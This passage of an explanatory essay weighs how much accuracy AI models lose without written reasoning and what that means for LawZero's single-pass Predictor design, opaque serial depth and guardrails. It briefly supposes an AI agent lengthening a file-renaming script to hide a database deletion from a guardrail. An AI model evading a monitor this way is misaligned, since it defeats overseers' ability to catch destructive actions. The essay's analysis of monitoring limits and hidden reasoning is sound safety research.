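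Addition shows a similar shortfall. A shallow circuit can add long lists of numbers, but when Sinha and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a total in a single reply without reasoning, it couldn't reliably look up and add even four. DeepSeek R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

He, Fan and colleagues measured how much accuracy four open reasoning models lose on ordinary mathematics without their written reasoning. They let each model finish its trace, replaced the text with filler, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME. The largest model solved the most MATH-500 problems without its trace, but the share of problems that depended on the trace was roughly the same for every model size.

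These figures probably overstate what a purpose-built predictor would lose. The models had learned to work with a trace, and nobody had trained them to answer after filler. They also had to produce the answer themselves. A predictor would instead receive a statement such as "the answer is 204" and return a probability, and checking a proposed answer is often easier than finding one.

### Which tasks lose least

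Judging what caused a rash probably takes fewer consecutive steps than competition mathematics. Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers for *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) and found that reasoning brought large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. Cox and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since reasoning helped their models more with logical deduction than with social acceptability.

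*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* explains the pattern in terms of circuits. It reports that written steps help only on the benchmarks it classifies as inherently serial, and not on those that a shallow circuit could solve. The classification is open to dispute, because complexity classes describe problems of unlimited size and a benchmark is a finite list of questions. For instance, the paper treats one collection of school science questions as a form of the odd-or-even problem. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) also found benefits beyond mathematics. It tested nine leading models on tasks that included calendar planning, navigation and spatial reasoning, and found that all nine could benefit from working step by step.

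TypeSafe AI introduced a single-pass predictor called Jev in September 2026. According to He, Fan and colleagues, Jev returns a probability distribution over the possible answers in one run, and its intended uses include classification, routing and guardrails. They think one pass can handle these tasks, and argue that a reasoning trace would therefore waste computation.

For guardrails, that depends on the action under review. Suppose an AI agent submits a script that renames five files many times and then deletes the one called "old". To judge whether the script destroys the patient database, the guardrail has to follow every renaming, which is the bed problem with files instead of patients. If the script is too long to follow in one pass, a calibrated guardrail would put the risk at about 20 percent and block the script. A poorly calibrated one might classify it as a routine cleanup and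 let it through. An agent could also lengthen the script to hide a deletion.

### Forecasting and calibration

A predictor that solves more problems doesn't necessarily give better probabilities. Reasoning clearly improved the probabilities in Filbry and colleagues' protein experiment, but the task there was a known calculation with every number in the prompt.

The evidence for reasoning is weaker on forecasting questions, which rarely come with such numbers. He, Shirado and colleagues measured belief entrenchment in forecasts, and Damani and colleagues found that calibration was worse after ordinary reinforcement learning. Both findings count against reasoning, but they come from different models and tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how much a reasoning trace helps or harms one model's forecasts of real events.

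Reasoning can affect calibration and discrimination differently. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 62 percent of the rashes on a ward come from the drug, a predictor that returns 0.62 for every patient is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the patients apart. Written reasoning that computes something useful may improve discrimination even if it makes the model overconfident.

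Developers can often correct overconfidence afterward. They look up how often events with a given reported probability actually happened, and replace the report with that frequency. This works poorly when the overconfidence comes from sampled guesses. Suppose half the patients have the original notes, with a posterior of 0.62, and the other half have a real positive skin test on file, with a posterior of 0.90. A system that reports after one sampled chain returns 0.90 for 60 percent of the first group, and for everyone in the second. Among all patients with a report of 0.90, the drug is to blame in

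$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.90}{0.8} \approx 0.80$$

of cases. The corrected report is therefore 0.80 for both groups, which is too high for one and too low for the other. The correction can't separate an invented test result from a real one, because both produced the same number. An accurate single-pass predictor would have returned 0.62 and 0.90.

A fair test would have one model answer the same forecasting questions directly, after one reasoning trace, and by averaging over many traces. The questions should concern events after the model's training data ended. Researchers would report calibration and discrimination separately, and compare questions that need a calculation with questions that don't. If traces helped only with the calculations, a predictor could answer most questions in one pass and use a trace or a program for the rest.

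### Reasoning in hidden states

Some architectures perform more steps without writing text. Coconut, a method by Shibo Hao and colleagues, feeds the network's final list of numbers for a token back in as the next input, in place of a word. Looped or recurrent-depth transformers run the same block of layers several times before they answer.

In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that looping adds depth efficiently. For problems like the five beds with $n$ instructions, their construction repeats a block of eight layers about $\log_2 n$ times and then runs nine more layers. With 1,024 instructions, it repeats the block ten times, for a total of 89 layers. With written reasoning, the number of steps must grow faster than $\log n$, and the straightforward method writes one arrangement per instruction. Like their other proofs, this one shows that such a network exists, but they also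 found in experiments that the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theory.

Some researchers append filler tokens or pauses to the input, which gives the network more room to compute in parallel but no additional sequential rounds. He, Fan and colleagues argue that this can recover the benefit of a chain only on tasks that a single pass could solve anyway. The same limit applies to a model trained to internalize its reasoning and answer at once, and to any method with a fixed number of hidden steps, because the number of steps has to grow with the problem.

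Hidden iteration isn't self-conditioning in the strict sense, because the network draws nothing at random. It can also carry several possibilities forward, with a weight for each. But repeating a calculation can still push an early estimate toward certainty without new evidence. If each repetition multiplies the log-odds for the drug by 1.2, a probability of 0.62 becomes 0.95 after ten repetitions. Training would discourage this if it scored the answer after ten repetitions, but perhaps not if developers trained the network with three repetitions and later ran it with ten.

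The main disadvantage is that people can't read the intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a way to measure this, based on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The opaque serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest path that doesn't pass through something people can interpret. Written tokens count as interpretable, unlike hidden states.

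If we count each layer as one step, a network with 80 layers has an opaque serial depth of about 80 when it answers at once. The depth is the same when it writes a 10,000-token trace, because each token interrupts the hidden path. If the network fed back 100 hidden states instead of tokens, the depth would be about 8,000. A single-pass answer comes with no explanation, but the number of layers limits how much consecutive reasoning the network can do without writing it down. Models that reason in hidden states lack that limit unless someone restricts the number of repetitions.

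A written trace isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, as the experiments with hints and steering showed. Still, researchers can delete or change its sentences and see what happens to the answer. To design such a test for hidden states, they first have to find out what the numbers represent. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning.

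A looped Predictor would satisfy LawZero's definition of statelessness, because its output would depend only on the query. It would also move reasoning from the Explainer's statements, which people can read, into the network.

### LawZero's claims about capability

Bengio and colleagues claim that their design keeps all of a language model's basic predictive power. Under Claim 4.9 of the formal paper, any Predictor that approximates its target well can, in principle, reproduce the next-token probabilities of an ordinary language model. They argue that contextualization removes no information from the text and only adds labels that separate claims from facts.

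They also describe how to recover the probabilities. Suppose a doctor's report begins "The rash was caused by the". For each token in the vocabulary, the software asks the Predictor how probable it is that the report continues with that token. The answers form a next-token distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 queries. If the software only needs to draw one token, it can repeatedly ask which half of the remaining vocabulary contains it, which takes about 17 queries.

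The same device could recreate the loop. If the software draws a word, adds it to the beginning of the report and queries the Predictor again, it has rebuilt a text generator that conditions on its own samples and simulates doctors. The Predictor would still answer each query honestly, so the claim implies that safety depends on the software around the Predictor as well as on the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and acknowledge that the paper "does not empirically verify" that current training methods meet it. The condition that the Predictor approximates its target well also assumes that the hardest part has been solved. Reproducing next-token probabilities would only match what a language model can do before it reasons. The experiments with erased traces suggest that much of what current systems can do in mathematics comes from long traces and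 the reinforcement learning that shapes them.

The Explainer might supply the missing steps. For the bed problem, it could list a statement such as "after the third instruction, the first patient is in bed 2" for every combination of instruction, patient and bed, which requires no working out. The Predictor would then judge the statements in order, with the earlier truth values in its context, so each judgment would need only the previous arrangement and one instruction. Twenty instructions would take 500 statements. A competent Predictor would give each statement a probability very close to 0 or 1, so drawing truth values would add little noise. The system would still be conditioning on its own results, but it would have computed them, and conditioning on them is harmless if they are correct.

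This shows that a system can reason through many steps without free text, but a problem with such a regular structure is unusually easy to break into parts. For a new proof, the Explainer would have to find the useful statements itself. If developers capped the number of statements at the same value for every question, the limits on fixed-depth computation would apply again.

In Appendix C.1, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a competitive AI must be an agent because it has to gather information, run experiments and use tools. They reply that separate, auditable software can do these things while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. They would permit a tool call only if it makes the answer to the current query more accurate, and new documents would have to be contextualized first.

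Tools could also make up for the limits of a single pass. A short program can follow thousands of bed instructions without error, and its output enters the system as a fact. But something has to write the program, and a model that writes it token by token is again conditioning on its own samples. A wrong program would give the Predictor a result correctly labeled as program output but answering a different question. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full system with tools to later work, so the argument that it would be competitive remains untested.

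Appendix C.2 discusses the amortization gap. The accuracy claims hold only in the limit, so Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer to reduce the error, on safety margins proportional to that error, and on abstaining when uncertainty is large.

A margin helps only if the error is small compared with the risks being judged. Suppose a guardrail should block any action with more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, and the Predictor's answers may be off by two percentage points. Even when the Predictor reports zero risk, the true risk could be 2 percent, so a cautious guardrail would have to block everything. For the guardrail to be useful, the Predictor's errors must be well below one percentage point, including on rare events and on plans with many steps, where single-pass answers are likely to be least accurate.

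LawZero's planned comparison with ordinary models of the same size would test whether the new training data and objective reduce ability. To measure how much ability is lost by giving up written reasoning, the comparison would also need to let the ordinary models reason at length and have the Predictor answer each question both with and without its Explainer.
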